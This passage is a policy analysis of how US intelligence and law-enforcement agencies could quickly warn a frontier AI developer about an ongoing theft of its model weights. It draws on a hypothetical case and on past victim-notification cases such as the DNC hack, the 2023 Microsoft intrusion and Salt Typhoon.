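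Whether the theft succeeds could depend on whether the FBI labels its request urgent or routine. An urgent request requires an answer within 24 hours, and a routine one generally gets an answer within seven days. With an urgent request, the operator might copy for one more night and reach about 45 per cent of the weights before the FBI could call the company. With a routine one, he could finish the remaining six nights of copying before the answer arrived. The urgent category is for imminent or immediate threats to US persons or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. A theft in progress from an American company should qualify, though the FBI has to justify the label.

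If the developer limited outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the operator would need 89 nights to copy all the weights. Even if the NSA took the full seven days, he would have only about 11 per cent of them by then.

The directive requires raw reports that identify a specific American target to include an unclassified tear line that indicates how credible the source is. These reports circulate among officials, so someone still has to pass the text to the company. The directive also lets agencies leave out several kinds of information, including details that identify a source, material that a foreign government supplied with restrictions, and "counterintelligence information". Foreign spying on an AI company is a counterintelligence matter almost by definition. The NSA could therefore follow the directive and still omit most of what the developer needs.

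Instead of writing a new text, the originator can downgrade the existing material to a lower classification. ODNI's *ICD 710* requires originators to use the lowest appropriate classification, but according to Pfaff and Ripley, intelligence officers often classify things "just to be on the safe side". As a check, the 2015 sharing act calls for oversight reports on whether agencies have classified indicators properly.

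Downgrading can also happen on a schedule. The address of the Dutch server might be very sensitive while the NSA is watching it and nearly harmless to release once the police have seized it. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, which proposes a classified centre for sharing information about AI threats, Hersman (2026) calls for such "time-driven downgrading". She is a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI and formerly ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. A schedule would help a developer investigate a past theft, but it would rarely work fast enough to stop one in progress.

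### Who at the company can read it

If the NSA won't release enough information in unclassified form, the FBI can look for someone at the developer who is allowed to read the classified version. That person normally needs a reason to know this information and a security clearance, which requires a background investigation. They also need a secure room to read the report in, since the FBI can't send it to an ordinary company email account. If the developer has no such room, its head of security may have to travel to a government office and leave their phone outside.

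The government can sometimes give someone without a clearance access to a particular piece of information through a one-time briefing, or "read-on". Hersman expects clearances for private-sector staff to remain slow and limited to US citizens, so she suggests that a small group of cleared experts do most of the work, with one-time briefings where necessary. This seems realistic for advice about long-term threats, but in an emergency the group is useful only if a member is immediately available and has the authority to act.

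The restriction to citizens is especially awkward for AI developers, which recruit staff from many countries. The person who best understands a company's model storage may be a Canadian or Indian citizen who isn't allowed to read the warning. Hersman argues that spreading sensitive information widely inside AI companies, especially where non-citizens are present, is neither realistic nor appropriate. The concern is legitimate because a foreign government can pressure an employee through relatives at home. But the rule also excludes people the developer already trusts with the weights, and it doesn't prevent theft by American citizens.

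As a result, the cleared person and the person who can fix the problem are often different people. A cleared executive may learn that hackers are using a contractor's account but be unable to tell the engineer who manages it. The executive can order the engineer to close the account without giving a reason. That may work for one account, but it works badly for stopping a training run that costs millions of dollars, because colleagues will reasonably ask why. Without knowing the reason, the engineer also can't notice that the order is mistaken or that the hackers have a second account.

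Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should do next. They ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, after a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. Their agenda includes giving AI companies classified threat intelligence and adapting personnel vetting to people who handle sensitive AI capabilities. Better vetting could reduce the risk from insiders, but it wouldn't by itself let a foreign engineer read a classified warning. To warn that engineer, the government would have to change its clearance rules or write better unclassified warnings, and it can do the second much sooner.

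Clearances also come in levels, and top-secret clearances take longer to obtain than secret ones, so most of a developer's cleared staff may hold only secret clearances. Pfaff and Ripley note that some agencies publish finished intelligence only on top-secret systems, which shuts out partners with secret clearances. A developer could spend a year getting its security team cleared and still be unable to see the relevant report.

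Alternatively, a cleared outsider could do the searching. The 2013 executive order expanded a programme that gives classified technical information to commercial security providers, which use it to protect infrastructure companies. If AI developers could join such a programme, a provider could search a developer's traffic for the address of the Dutch server without revealing the address to the developer's employees. This would suit a simple search at the edge of the network, but it would be much less useful for finding out who had opened which files, because the provider would need access to the developer's most sensitive systems.

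### One report in three versions

*Section 121 information and analysis*, a law reproduced by PocketLaw, requires the Department of Homeland Security to prepare intelligence in both classified and unclassified formats when the department expects a private company to benefit. In the hypothetical case, officials might write three versions of the NSA's report.

| Version | What it contains | Who can read it | What an engineer could do |
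|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | The operator's message and name, the contractor's account, the server's address, the hours of copying and the expected finishing date | Staff with a top-secret clearance and permission to see this source's reporting, in a secure room | Find the transfer within minutes, work out how much has gone and stop it, but not explain the reason to uncleared colleagues |
| Secret | A state-backed group is copying files from model storage at night through a contractor's account; the server's address | Staff with at least a secret clearance, in an approved room | Check contractors' accounts and nightly transfers, but not enter the address into the company's ordinary search tools |
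| Unclassified | A potentially credible report that someone is using a contractor's account to copy large files from model storage overnight | Anyone the developer chooses, including foreign nationals | Review every contractor account and all overnight traffic from model storage, then suspend anything suspicious |

The top-secret version would save an engineer the most time, but probably no engineer at the company could read it. If one could, they would have to leave the room where they read it and act on what they remembered. They might close the account at once, or they might first slow the transfer to look like a network fault, so that the hackers didn't suspect anyone was reading their messages. Slowing the transfer first protects the NSA's source better but leaves the hackers inside for longer. The engineer could weigh these risks only because the full report explains how the NSA knows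 about the hackers.

The secret version contains the server's address, which is the quickest thing to search for, but typing a classified address into the company's log search would put classified information on an ordinary computer network. The FBI would have to ask the NSA to declassify the address. One way to make declassifying it safer is to hide it in an unclassified list of, say, 200 addresses that the government already associates with hackers. The engineer could search for all of them at once, and anyone who later saw the list couldn't tell which address had prompted it.

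The unclassified version would take longer to use. If the developer has 300 contractor accounts, an engineer might need several hours to check which of them had read files from model storage at night, and could miss a transfer that the hackers had split among several machines. But the whole team could help, starting as soon as the FBI called. Because the hackers would need only six more nights to finish copying, a decent unclassified warning that evening would be more useful than a top-secret briefing the following week.

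All of this depends on the tear line containing something specific. A more cautious originator might approve only a sentence saying that foreign actors are seeking advanced AI models, which every frontier developer already knows. The useful version adds that the thieves are using a contractor's account to copy from model storage at night. A developer with good monitoring could have discovered each of those facts on its own, so the hackers could assume that was how they were caught. The operator's name and the date he expects to finish are different, because the developer could hardly have learned them without help.

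The FBI could also send the unclassified text to the engineers and show the top-secret report to one cleared executive. The executive couldn't tell the engineers how the government knew, but could tell them that the warning was serious enough to justify working through the night.

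## How hacking victims are notified, and where it fails

Once officials have approved the wording of a warning, someone has to get it to the right person at the company. The FBI has done this for many thousands of hacked organisations, but its warnings have sometimes come late, contained too little detail or reached someone who couldn't do much about them. The FBI would normally use the same process to warn an AI developer.

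### How the FBI notifies a victim

The most detailed public description of the process is in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, published in March 2019. Some names and systems have probably changed since then.

A notification starts when CyWatch, a unit of the FBI's Cyber Division that coordinates responses to hacking, learns of a victim. The information can come from an FBI investigation, another agency or the victim itself. CyWatch rates the incident on a government-wide severity scale and creates a "lead", or work request, in the FBI's case management system. The lead goes to a supervisor at headquarters who manages that threat and decides whether to notify the victim.

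If the supervisor approves, CyWatch sends another lead to whichever of the FBI's 56 field offices covers the victim's location. An agent there finds a contact at the company and visits, phones or emails them. Agents prefer to visit unless they already know the company. They pass on as much as they can without disclosing classified information, and often ask for logs and for permission to monitor the company's systems. The company can refuse unless the FBI has a subpoena or other legal order. The FBI also records the notification in a database it shares with other agencies, partly so two agencies don't warn the same victim. At the time of the audit, the database was Cyber Guardian, which the FBI planned to replace in 2019.

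For serious incidents, the agencies involved should first hold a conference call to agree on who will contact the victim and what to tell them. They aim to hold it within four hours of identifying the incident. If they identify it outside business hours, they aim for the first four hours of the next business day, unless the incident needs a faster response. If an agency noticed a 44-hour transfer of model weights starting on a Friday evening and nobody marked it as urgent, the thief could finish on Sunday afternoon, before the call.

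The FBI's rules are less clear about what to do when a warning might disrupt an investigation. According to the audit, the Cyber Division's policy guide requires agents to *consider* notifying the victim even then. The privacy group EPIC, which obtained the procedures through a lawsuit, says in *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) that they make clear notification *should* occur in such cases. An agent who considered warning an AI developer and decided against it would have followed the rule as the auditors describe it, but not as EPIC does.

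### What the 2019 audit found

The auditors examined about 20,000 database entries from November 2014 to December 2017. They also interviewed 51 FBI officials, visited six field offices and heard from 14 organisations that the FBI had notified, including companies, universities and public utilities.

Seven of the 14 said at least one notification had come too late, or with too little detail, for them to respond meaningfully to the intrusion. One company heard about an intrusion nine months after it happened. The FBI's information was thorough, but the company had trouble finding logs that old and had to hire outside help. In another case, the FBI notified the wrong contact.

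Fourteen organisations are too few to show how common these problems were. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, the true share of organisations with such a complaint could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The seven that complained may also have received other notifications that were good, and many of the 14 spoke highly of the FBI. But FBI staff acknowledged that timeliness was a problem, so the complaints are credible.

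Notifications lacked detail for two main reasons. First, the agent who contacts a victim often hasn't worked on the case and knows only what the lead contains. Some field offices wrote much better leads than others, and the FBI's policy guide explained when to notify a victim but not what to tell them. Second, intelligence from other agencies was nearly always classified at the secret level or above. Agents told the auditors that a helpful notification needs the affected network addresses, the dates of the activity, something the victim can search for in its logs and, where the case is classified, a tear line (an unclassified version that can be shared).

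Intelligence reports can also mask the names and network addresses of American organisations, and the auditors found that protecting victims' identities had delayed some notifications. In the hypothetical case of the NSA and the Californian developer, the FBI might have to wait for both the company's name and wording it could use.

The auditors couldn't calculate the average delay because the database was too unreliable. At least 61 notifications were dated before the incidents they were about. Of 31 field agents interviewed, 29 didn't use the type of lead that would flag a notification for the database, and five had never heard of it. Some agents had a reason to avoid registering victims properly, because registration could trigger a letter about victims' legal rights. One agent feared that the letter would scare companies out of letting the FBI monitor their systems.

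The records were worst for national security cases, which a theft of model weights would probably become. In one such investigation, about two-thirds of the notifications the auditors looked for were missing from the database, although the FBI said it hadn't fully entered these cases until the end of 2015. In the most sensitive investigations, whose files only approved staff can open, CyWatch could see that someone had notified a victim but not which victim. The Department of Homeland Security, which also warned victims, appeared not to record most of its notifications. The two agencies could therefore call the same developer without knowing it, or each could assume that the other had called.

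The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General made 13 recommendations, and the FBI accepted all 12 addressed to it. The FBI promised to set the minimum information a notification must contain, train agents to record victims properly and work with the NSA to get unclassified information faster. The auditors had also asked for standards of timeliness, but the FBI offered only "additional guidance".

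There is little public evidence of what has changed since then. After Chinese hackers stole email from Microsoft customers in 2023, the FBI received a list of affected accounts on 10 July and had identified nearly all of the owners by 25 July. That is reasonably quick for hundreds of accounts, but the case may not be typical because the victims included a cabinet secretary and an ambassador.

### Warnings before ransomware strikes

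CISA has a programme for warning victims of ransomware, which criminals use to encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment. The criminals normally break in hours to days before they encrypt anything, according to Security Affairs' *CISA announced the Pre-Ransomware Notifications initiative*, and CISA tries to reach the victim before the encryption starts.

CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) credits security researchers, infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies with helping to build the notification programme. For instance, a researcher watching a ransomware gang's server might see a hospital's computers connecting to it and tell CISA, which would then contact the hospital.

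CISA warned more than 1,200 organisations in 2023, including over 60 in the first months of the year. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA shared 294 of that year's alerts with 27 partner countries. CISA sent 2,131 warnings in 2024, bringing the total to 3,368, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA's 2024 Review Highlights Major Efforts in Cybersecurity Industry Collaboration*. DeGrazia's *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, a later summary of an August livestream with a CISA official, puts the total at more than 4,300. That implies roughly 1,000 more warnings over at least seven months, so the pace seems to have fallen from about 180 a month to fewer than 150. These totals don't show how active the programme was in 2026.

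DeGrazia also reports an estimate that the warnings may have prevented $9 billion in damage, or about $2 million per warning. The figure is very uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without a warning, and some victims would have stopped the attack themselves. But a phone call costs little, and the programme would be worthwhile even if each warning prevented only $20,000 in damage.

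A programme like this is fragile because it relies on personal relationships. Researchers bring tips to officials they trust, and someone has to work out who owns a network address and persuade a stranger to act. If only a few officials do this work, their departure could badly slow warnings even if the programme officially continued.

The time available to stop a theft of weights could be similar, at least where the developer doesn't limit outgoing data. But CISA can act quickly because private researchers can give it information that was never classified. The same approach could work against criminals who break into an AI developer from servers that researchers already watch, but it would help much less against a foreign intelligence service whose activity only another intelligence service can see.

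Risky Business' *CISA sent 2,100 pre-ransomware alerts this year* calls the programme unique among the world's cybersecurity agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a more automated alternative called Early Warning. Organisations register their domain names and network addresses for free, and the service checks them against threat information and emails the organisation when it finds a match. The NCSC doesn't have to look for a contact, and recipients are less likely to mistake the emails for fraud because they signed up for them.

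Automation also limits what Early Warning can do. It can't alert a company about an address the company forgot to register, which is a real risk for AI developers that keep renting computing power from new providers. An email may sit unread overnight, whereas a person could keep phoning until someone answered. Early Warning would be a sensible backstop for a British AI developer, but it couldn't replace a call about a particular contractor's account.

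### The calls to the Democratic National Committee

In September 2015, FBI Special Agent Adrian Hawkins phoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party's national organisation, to report that hackers had broken into at least one DNC computer. The New York Times' *The Perfect Weapon* describes them as "the Dukes", a cyberespionage team linked to the Russian government that the FBI had spent years trying to remove from White House and State Department email systems.

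The switchboard transferred Hawkins to the help desk, which transferred him to Yared Tamene. Tamene, who worked for an outside contractor, was the DNC's IT director and oversaw the help desk. Graham Cluley's *The shocking failure in how the FBI warned the DNC* quotes a Times passage describing how Tamene was left to work out, largely on his own, how to respond and even whether the caller was really from the FBI. Hawkins hadn't come in person, and he couldn't send an email because the hackers might have read it.

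Tamene told the House Intelligence Committee under oath that he took the call seriously and rated his concern at the time as four or five out of ten (*Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes*, 2017). Hawkins had asked him to look for web traffic to an address with a particular ending, but gave him no dates, times or full addresses. Tamene's team searched the logs and found nothing. They also looked up "the Dukes" and found one useful article, but Tamene didn't realize these were the same hackers that other security companies called APT29 or Cozy Bear.

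Hawkins called or texted at least once a month through the autumn. As Tamene understood it, the information came from intelligence agencies and was about three weeks to a month old when he heard it. In November Hawkins mentioned Russians, though Tamene didn't recall him mentioning the Russian government. Tamene told the committee that the information was "frustrating in how redacted it was".

They finally met in February 2016. Hawkins brought a few stapled strips of paper listing the times of suspicious connections in December, but not the addresses. The team searched for activity from November to January and again found nothing. Hawkins then sent a list of staff email addresses that the hackers had targeted, with subject lines and times. The team confirmed most of these attempts within hours or days. Spam filters had blocked all but one, and the recipient of that one had deleted it unopened.

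In April the FBI asked for records of the DNC's email traffic. Tamene realised that he needed legal approval, so the DNC's chief operating officer and lawyers became involved. On 28 April his team noticed someone opening several users' password stores, which turned out to be the work of a different Russian group, Fancy Bear. Tamene sent the records to the FBI the next day. The DNC contacted the security company CrowdStrike that weekend, and within about 15 days CrowdStrike had found both groups. The DNC finished removing them on 13 June, nine months after the first call.

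Doubts about the caller can explain only part of this delay, since Tamene kept taking Hawkins's calls and eventually met him. The missing details probably mattered more. The team could quickly confirm the targeted emails because it had exact subject lines and times, whereas in September it had little more than the end of a web address. But better details in September might not have been enough. The times Hawkins provided in February didn't reveal the hackers, and Tamene credited CrowdStrike's tools with finding Cozy Bear and didn't know whether his team would have managed it without them.

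The DNC could have hired CrowdStrike months earlier if someone with the authority to do so had understood the warning. Tamene reported each conversation to his supervisor, but Hawkins had sensibly asked him to be stealthy, so he did this only in person or by phone, and no email reached senior staff. Hawkins kept seeing signs of hackers that Tamene couldn't find, and either of them could have treated this as a reason to involve the DNC's executives. If the FBI warns an AI developer, the agent should ask for someone who can hire outside investigators and disconnect systems, even if an engineer is easier to reach.

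### The Microsoft notices that looked like spam

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, examined the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

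The State Department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft began notifying affected organisations around 19 June and individuals around 4 July. It sent the notices by text message, by email to recovery addresses and as pop-ups in a login app. Some victims later told the FBI that they had mistaken the notices for spam and ignored them.

Congressman Don Bacon received an email prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked strange, so he changed the password directly instead of using the link, as security training advises. This protected him from a possible fraud, but he didn't learn that hackers had got into his account until the FBI contacted him a month later.

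The FBI first planned to notify only the officials with the most sensitive information. When it learned that some victims didn't know about the intrusion, it decided to notify every account owner it had identified. It also gave them a public advisory and Microsoft's own explanation, which they could check independently. In Britain, Microsoft notified 63 high-profile people, and the NCSC worried that some would ignore the notice. The NCSC briefed the most sensitive victims individually, but identifying them first was slow. Microsoft knew who they were, but the law and its contracts limited what it could tell governments without the victims' consent.

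The board recommended that cloud companies develop better ways to notify and support victims, including an alert system that victims would recognise as genuine. This is a good idea, but a distinctive design wouldn't be enough, because criminals could copy it. A safer alert would appear after the victim had logged in as usual, or would tell them to call a number they could find for themselves. Such a system is hard to build for millions of email users. It should be much easier for the few frontier AI developers, since an agency could agree on a procedure with each in advance.

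Even victims who believed the warning could have trouble using it. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that hackers had entered the department's systems, and at first reported that they had taken data on 21 June. Logs later showed that they had first got in on 6 June. Commerce couldn't check this itself because it hadn't bought the more expensive licence that included the necessary logs. If it had searched only around 21 June, it would have missed the first two weeks of the intrusion.

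### What a usable warning needs

These cases suggest that a usable warning needs at least five things: a sender the company can verify, a named contact who is reachable at any hour, something to search for, rules on who may see the warning, and confirmation that the right person has it. For the Californian developer whose weights are leaving at night, it might look like this:

> This is the FBI's San Francisco field office. Please confirm this message through the number we agreed with your company. We believe someone is using a contractor's account to copy large files from your model storage overnight. The copying began around 3 March, but search from 1 February. You may tell anyone whose help you need. Do not discuss this on company email or chat. Within one hour, tell us who is leading your response.

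The company must be able to verify the sender because a false warning can itself be an attack. Someone posing as an FBI agent could ask for sensitive logs or persuade a developer to shut down a training run. The recipient should call back on a number the company already has, not one given in the message. This takes a few minutes if both sides have arranged it beforehand, but could take hours if a night-shift employee has to find the right FBI office.

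The named contact needs at least one deputy, who can take the warning if the contact is asleep, traveling or has changed jobs. Both need the authority to suspend accounts and stop transfers without waiting for board approval. The agency should also have a way to reach someone outside the security team in case the suspected thief is on that team. A general switchboard is a poor substitute for a named contact, as the DNC case shows.

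The developer also needs something it can look for in its logs, such as a network address, a file hash, an account name or a range of dates. An agency that can't release an address may still be able to release a time window. Tamene called this "hugely helpful" in narrowing a search, even though his team found nothing. The window should be wider than the agency's evidence suggests, because intruders are often active before the agency first sees them.

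Agencies already have simple handling rules, the Traffic Light Protocol. In the version described in the audit, red information is for named individuals only, amber may go to people in the organisation who need it, green may circulate within the wider community, and white has no limits. A warning about stolen weights would usually have to be amber or less restrictive, because one person could rarely investigate alone. The rules should also specify whom the recipient *must* inform. Hawkins explained how to keep the hackers from noticing the investigation, but the DNC's executives also needed to know about it.

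Confirmation is particularly valuable because it lets the agency notice when something else has failed. As an invented example, suppose that each of the other four elements works nine times out of ten, independently of the rest. The chance that all four work is about 66 per cent:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

If the agency hears nothing within an hour and tries again with a different contact, and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 88 per cent:

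1 − (1 − 0.66)² ≈ 0.88

The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a vague warning would be vague to everyone who received it. But the effort of a second call is small compared with the harm of a stolen model.

The company's reply should name the person in charge and describe what they have searched. Confirming receipt isn't enough, because the FBI had that from Tamene for months. If the company then finds nothing while the agency still sees data leaving, the agency should contact a more senior executive the same day and suggest bringing in outside investigators.

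## Standing arrangements in other sectors

Some industries settle with the government, before any intrusion, who should talk to whom and how much to reveal. Defence contractors and power companies sign agreements, and nuclear operators accept duties along with their licences. The FBI and the Democratic National Committee had to work out these questions while Russian hackers were already inside the committee's network. AI developers could copy parts of the other industries' arrangements, although there is little public evidence of how many intrusions those arrangements stop.

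### Defence contractors

The US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs a voluntary programme through which the department and its contractors exchange information about hackers. In 2012 the programme accepted only the roughly 2,650 contractors that could store classified information. The Department of Defense (2024) later opened it to any contractor with an unclassified computer system that handles sensitive military information, which could mean up to 80,000 companies.

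Few of the companies that may be eligible have joined the programme. It had about 1,000 members in 2024 and a little over 1,300 in early 2026, according to slides published by AFCEA, a military communications association. The 2026 figure is under 2 per cent of those companies and about half of what the department had forecast for the second year after the change. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that the programme had briefly stopped admitting contractors, which may explain part of the shortfall.

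The Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015) requires every contractor that handles sensitive military information, whether or not it has joined the programme, to report a cyber incident affecting that information within 72 hours of discovering it. The contractor must also keep copies of the affected systems and its network traffic records for at least 90 days, and let the department examine them on request. A similar rule for AI developers would be useful after a theft of weights, because traffic records may be the only way to tell how much of a file was taken.

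In return, members of the programme receive indicators of compromise (technical traces to search for), analyses of malicious software, and advice. They don't have to use any of it. DC3 also passes on what members report, but normally removes their names first.

A company can join without a security clearance, but to receive classified reports electronically it needs a clearance at the secret level or above, approved storage, and access to the department's secure communications. Members may normally share even unclassified material only with US citizens who need it, and use it only on systems in the United States. The department can make exceptions case by case. If an unclassified warning to an AI developer came under these terms, the developer would need permission before showing it to a Canadian engineer.

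The DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3) sent out 1,260 threat reports and 131,000 indicators in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about 360 indicators a day, too many to check by hand. Johnson (2026), a promotional video, describes a free service that detects and blocks threats automatically, and the *DC3 Annual Report 2025* describes a new platform for sending threat information straight to members' machines.

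The NSA offers defence contractors other free help through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), lists threat intelligence and penetration testing, in which friendly experts try to break in. The NSA also offers a filter that blocks a company's computers from looking up web addresses known to be malicious. The filter takes little effort to use and requires no staff with security clearances, but it would not stop a thief who sent model weights directly to a server's numerical address.

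It is hard to tell how much these programmes help. When the Defense Department expanded its programme, it estimated the costs in detail, down to $36.31 per application, but described the benefits only in general terms. ExecutiveGov repeats a claim that up to 95 per cent of the programme's threat data is unavailable from commercial sources. That data is not necessarily useful, however, and one industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical details that companies can get themselves. They also cite a 2019 survey in which fewer than one in five security staff named a government programme as their main source of threat information.

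### Why Transportation Command didn't know

The best evidence about the defence arrangements comes from a failure involving US Transportation Command, which relies heavily on private companies to move troops and equipment around the world. Commercial airlines provide more than 90 per cent of its passenger capacity. In 2013 Senate investigators asked how much the command knew about hackers in its contractors' networks.

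The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, completed in 2014, identified about 50 intrusions or other incidents in roughly a year. At least 20 were successful intrusions by an "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled attackers who often work for governments. Transportation Command knew about two of these 20, all of which the investigators' sources attributed to China.

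According to the committee's press release, *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, investigators learned of 11 of the 20 intrusions by asking a small group of contractors. The FBI or parts of the Defense Department already knew about the other nine. The command knew about one intrusion in each group, and in both cases the contractor had reported it.

The contractors mostly didn't report intrusions because they didn't think they had to. Since 2010 the command had put a clause in its contracts requiring companies to report certain intrusions. More than 80 companies were subject to it, but by August 2013 the command had received two reports, both from companies that thought the clause didn't apply and reported anyway. The command wanted companies to report any break-in to a system that held military information, but some contractors thought they had to report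 only if the hackers had taken or altered that information. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the investigators understood it as the command did.

One technology company suffered 24 of the 32 intrusions that the contractors described, including those by less skilled attackers. Its contract contained the clause only as an option, which the command had never exercised. Another company thought the clause covered only one network, run by a subcontractor, but then found that its own systems also held documents from the contract.

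Even when everyone understood the clause, it had a bigger gap because it covered only systems that held military information at the time of the break-in. An airline that had promised its planes for wartime use, but flew almost no military flights in peacetime, might have very few such systems. Chinese hackers could break into the rest of its network and wait there until the command needed the planes.

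Inside government, information about the incidents failed to reach the command for different reasons. The FBI had notified 16 of the command's contractors about 20 incidents, 15 of which involved advanced attackers. The Air Force's investigative service knew about 11 of those 15 but needed permission to pass the information on, under an agreement with the FBI. Neither it nor the Defense Department's agency for contractor security, which also received FBI reports, asked for permission. The Senate Armed Services Committee found no rule that should have stopped the agencies from telling the command.

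The Air Force investigators said that most of the reports described only deceptive emails and didn't include the hackers' reasons for choosing the victim. The investigators gave priority to cases with a clear connection to the Air Force. They might have seen a connection if they had known which companies the command depended on, but the command didn't give them or the FBI a list until 30 January 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over. The list contained 80 companies and didn't mark the most important ones.

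DC3 knew about ten successful intrusions at six of the command's contractors, but the command knew about only one of them. DC3 normally removed victims' names from its reports to encourage companies to come forward. The command could request a name if it explained why it needed it, but it couldn't give a reason because it couldn't tell whether an intrusion mattered to it without knowing who the victim was. DC3 could have waived anonymity for national security reasons, but the command never asked it to.

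In these cases the FBI had warned the victims, but nobody told the organisation that depended on them. The same could easily happen to an AI developer whose weights or passwords are held by another company. Suppose the FBI finds hackers inside a small data centre operator and warns it properly. If the FBI doesn't know that a frontier developer rents machines there, it has no reason to call the developer, and the operator may not think to do so. Each developer could reduce this risk by giving the FBI a confidential list of the suppliers that can reach its weights, ranked by importance. The list would need protection, since a thief could use it to decide where to look, but it would take almost no effort to write.

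Congress and the Defense Department fixed part of the problem. In 2015 the department extended mandatory reporting to any incident that affects a contractor's ability to provide "operationally critical support", such as airlift in a crisis. But the 2024 expansion of the programme that helps contractors discover incidents left out critical contractors whose systems hold no sensitive military information. An airline in that position must report serious incidents but can't join the programme. The department said it would refer such companies to other agencies.

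### Sensors at power companies

The power industry's main arrangement, the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), goes further by letting government analysts look at a company's network traffic. It began as a small trial in the early 2010s. The industry's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which firms exchange threat information, manages CRISP, and the Department of Energy and participating utilities share the costs. According to the department, those utilities serve about three-quarters of electricity customers in the continental United States. Joining is voluntary, and the price has discouraged smaller utilities.

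Each utility installs a device where its network meets the internet. The device sends encrypted records of the traffic to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre. Analysts there compare the records with indicators of compromise, including classified ones. If a utility's computer has been contacting a server that a foreign intelligence service controls, the analysts can alert the utility and suggest what to do. Some utility staff have security clearances and can attend classified briefings, but engineers don't need a clearance to act on an ordinary alert.

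In the hypothetical case of the Californian AI developer, the analysts could look for the Dutch server's classified address in the developer's traffic and identify which machine was sending the data. The alert might still expose the NSA's source if the developer reacted too visibly, but the engineers would not have to search hundreds of accounts.

The sensors work best when the government already knows something about the attacker. They would probably miss a thief using a new server that no agency had linked to hacking. They also record who is communicating with whom more easily than what they say, because much internet traffic is encrypted. This limitation matters less for stolen weights, since a two-terabyte transfer is conspicuous even if nobody can read it.

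AI developers would have good reasons to hesitate. The traffic crossing a chatbot company's network border includes millions of customers' requests, whereas a utility's mostly concerns its own operations. Even if the government couldn't read the requests, it could learn when a particular person or foreign company was using the service. Restricting the sensors to the networks where a developer trains and stores models would leave out the machines that answer customers, which also hold copies of the weights. Developers also rent computing power from many providers, so there is no single network border where a sensor could be placed.

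The evidence that CRISP works is mostly its popularity with large utilities, which help pay for it and could leave. This is better evidence than a list of reports sent, because companies tend not to keep paying for something they find useless. But their participation doesn't show how many break-ins the programme has caught, or how many a commercial monitoring service would have caught without the government's classified information.

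### How carriers learned of Salt Typhoon

Telephone companies have worked closely with US security agencies for decades. Large carriers employ cleared staff, carry out court-ordered wiretaps and have their own ISAC. Chinese state hackers whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon still spent a long time inside several carriers. US officials said in December 2024 that the campaign had probably begun one to two years earlier. The hackers stole records of customers' calls, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about wiretaps.

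Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said in January 2025 that her agency had first seen the hackers on federal networks, before it knew that they were part of Salt Typhoon. She said that this discovery, along with tips from companies, had helped investigators get access to servers the hackers were renting. In October 2024 the FBI and CISA said that they had notified affected telecom carriers immediately after the FBI identified the activity. They didn't say when they notified them, so outsiders can't work out how long the carriers waited to be told.

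Some carriers found signs of hacking themselves. T-Mobile said in November 2024 that it had noticed attempts to enter its systems from another carrier's network and had cut the connection. The other carrier's security team might not have known that hackers were using its network. Frontier AI developers have fewer direct connections with each other than carriers do, but they share cloud providers and suppliers, so one developer might notice an attack that began at a company serving several of them.

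In late December 2024 Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said that a ninth carrier had found the hackers after the government told companies how to look for them. This is some of the clearest public evidence that a standing relationship with an industry can help. The government could help this carrier without knowing it was a victim, because it described the hackers' methods to companies that might be. A similar message to every frontier developer would take a few phone calls. It would also protect sources better than a warning to one company, because the thief couldn't tell which victim had prompted it.

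Close ties did not make up for weak basic security, though. Neuberger said that in one case an administrator's account had given access to more than 100,000 routers, the devices that direct network traffic. Hackers with that much access can do a lot of damage in the hours after a warning arrives. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against such intrusions, but it withdrew the ruling that November. The carriers had argued that the ruling was legally unsound and that voluntary cooperation was working.

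The public may never get a full account of who knew what. The Cyber Safety Review Board had begun investigating Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a long technical advisory that would help a carrier search its network but contains little about how the first warnings went.

### Vaccine developers in 2020

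In 2020 the US government built an arrangement for vaccine developers in a few months, while those for carriers and utilities had taken years. Through Operation Warp Speed, it was paying several companies to develop or manufacture Covid-19 vaccines, so it knew which companies mattered and had regular contact with them. The NSA, the FBI and CISA helped protect them. CISA, for example, offered free scans for weaknesses in the companies' internet-connected systems.

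In July 2020 US prosecutors unsealed charges against two Chinese hackers, alleging that in January one of them had examined the network of a Massachusetts biotechnology company known to be working on a vaccine. Moderna later confirmed to Reuters that the FBI had contacted it about "information reconnaissance activities" by the group. Reconnaissance can range from checking a public website for flaws to looking for valuable accounts. China denied any involvement.

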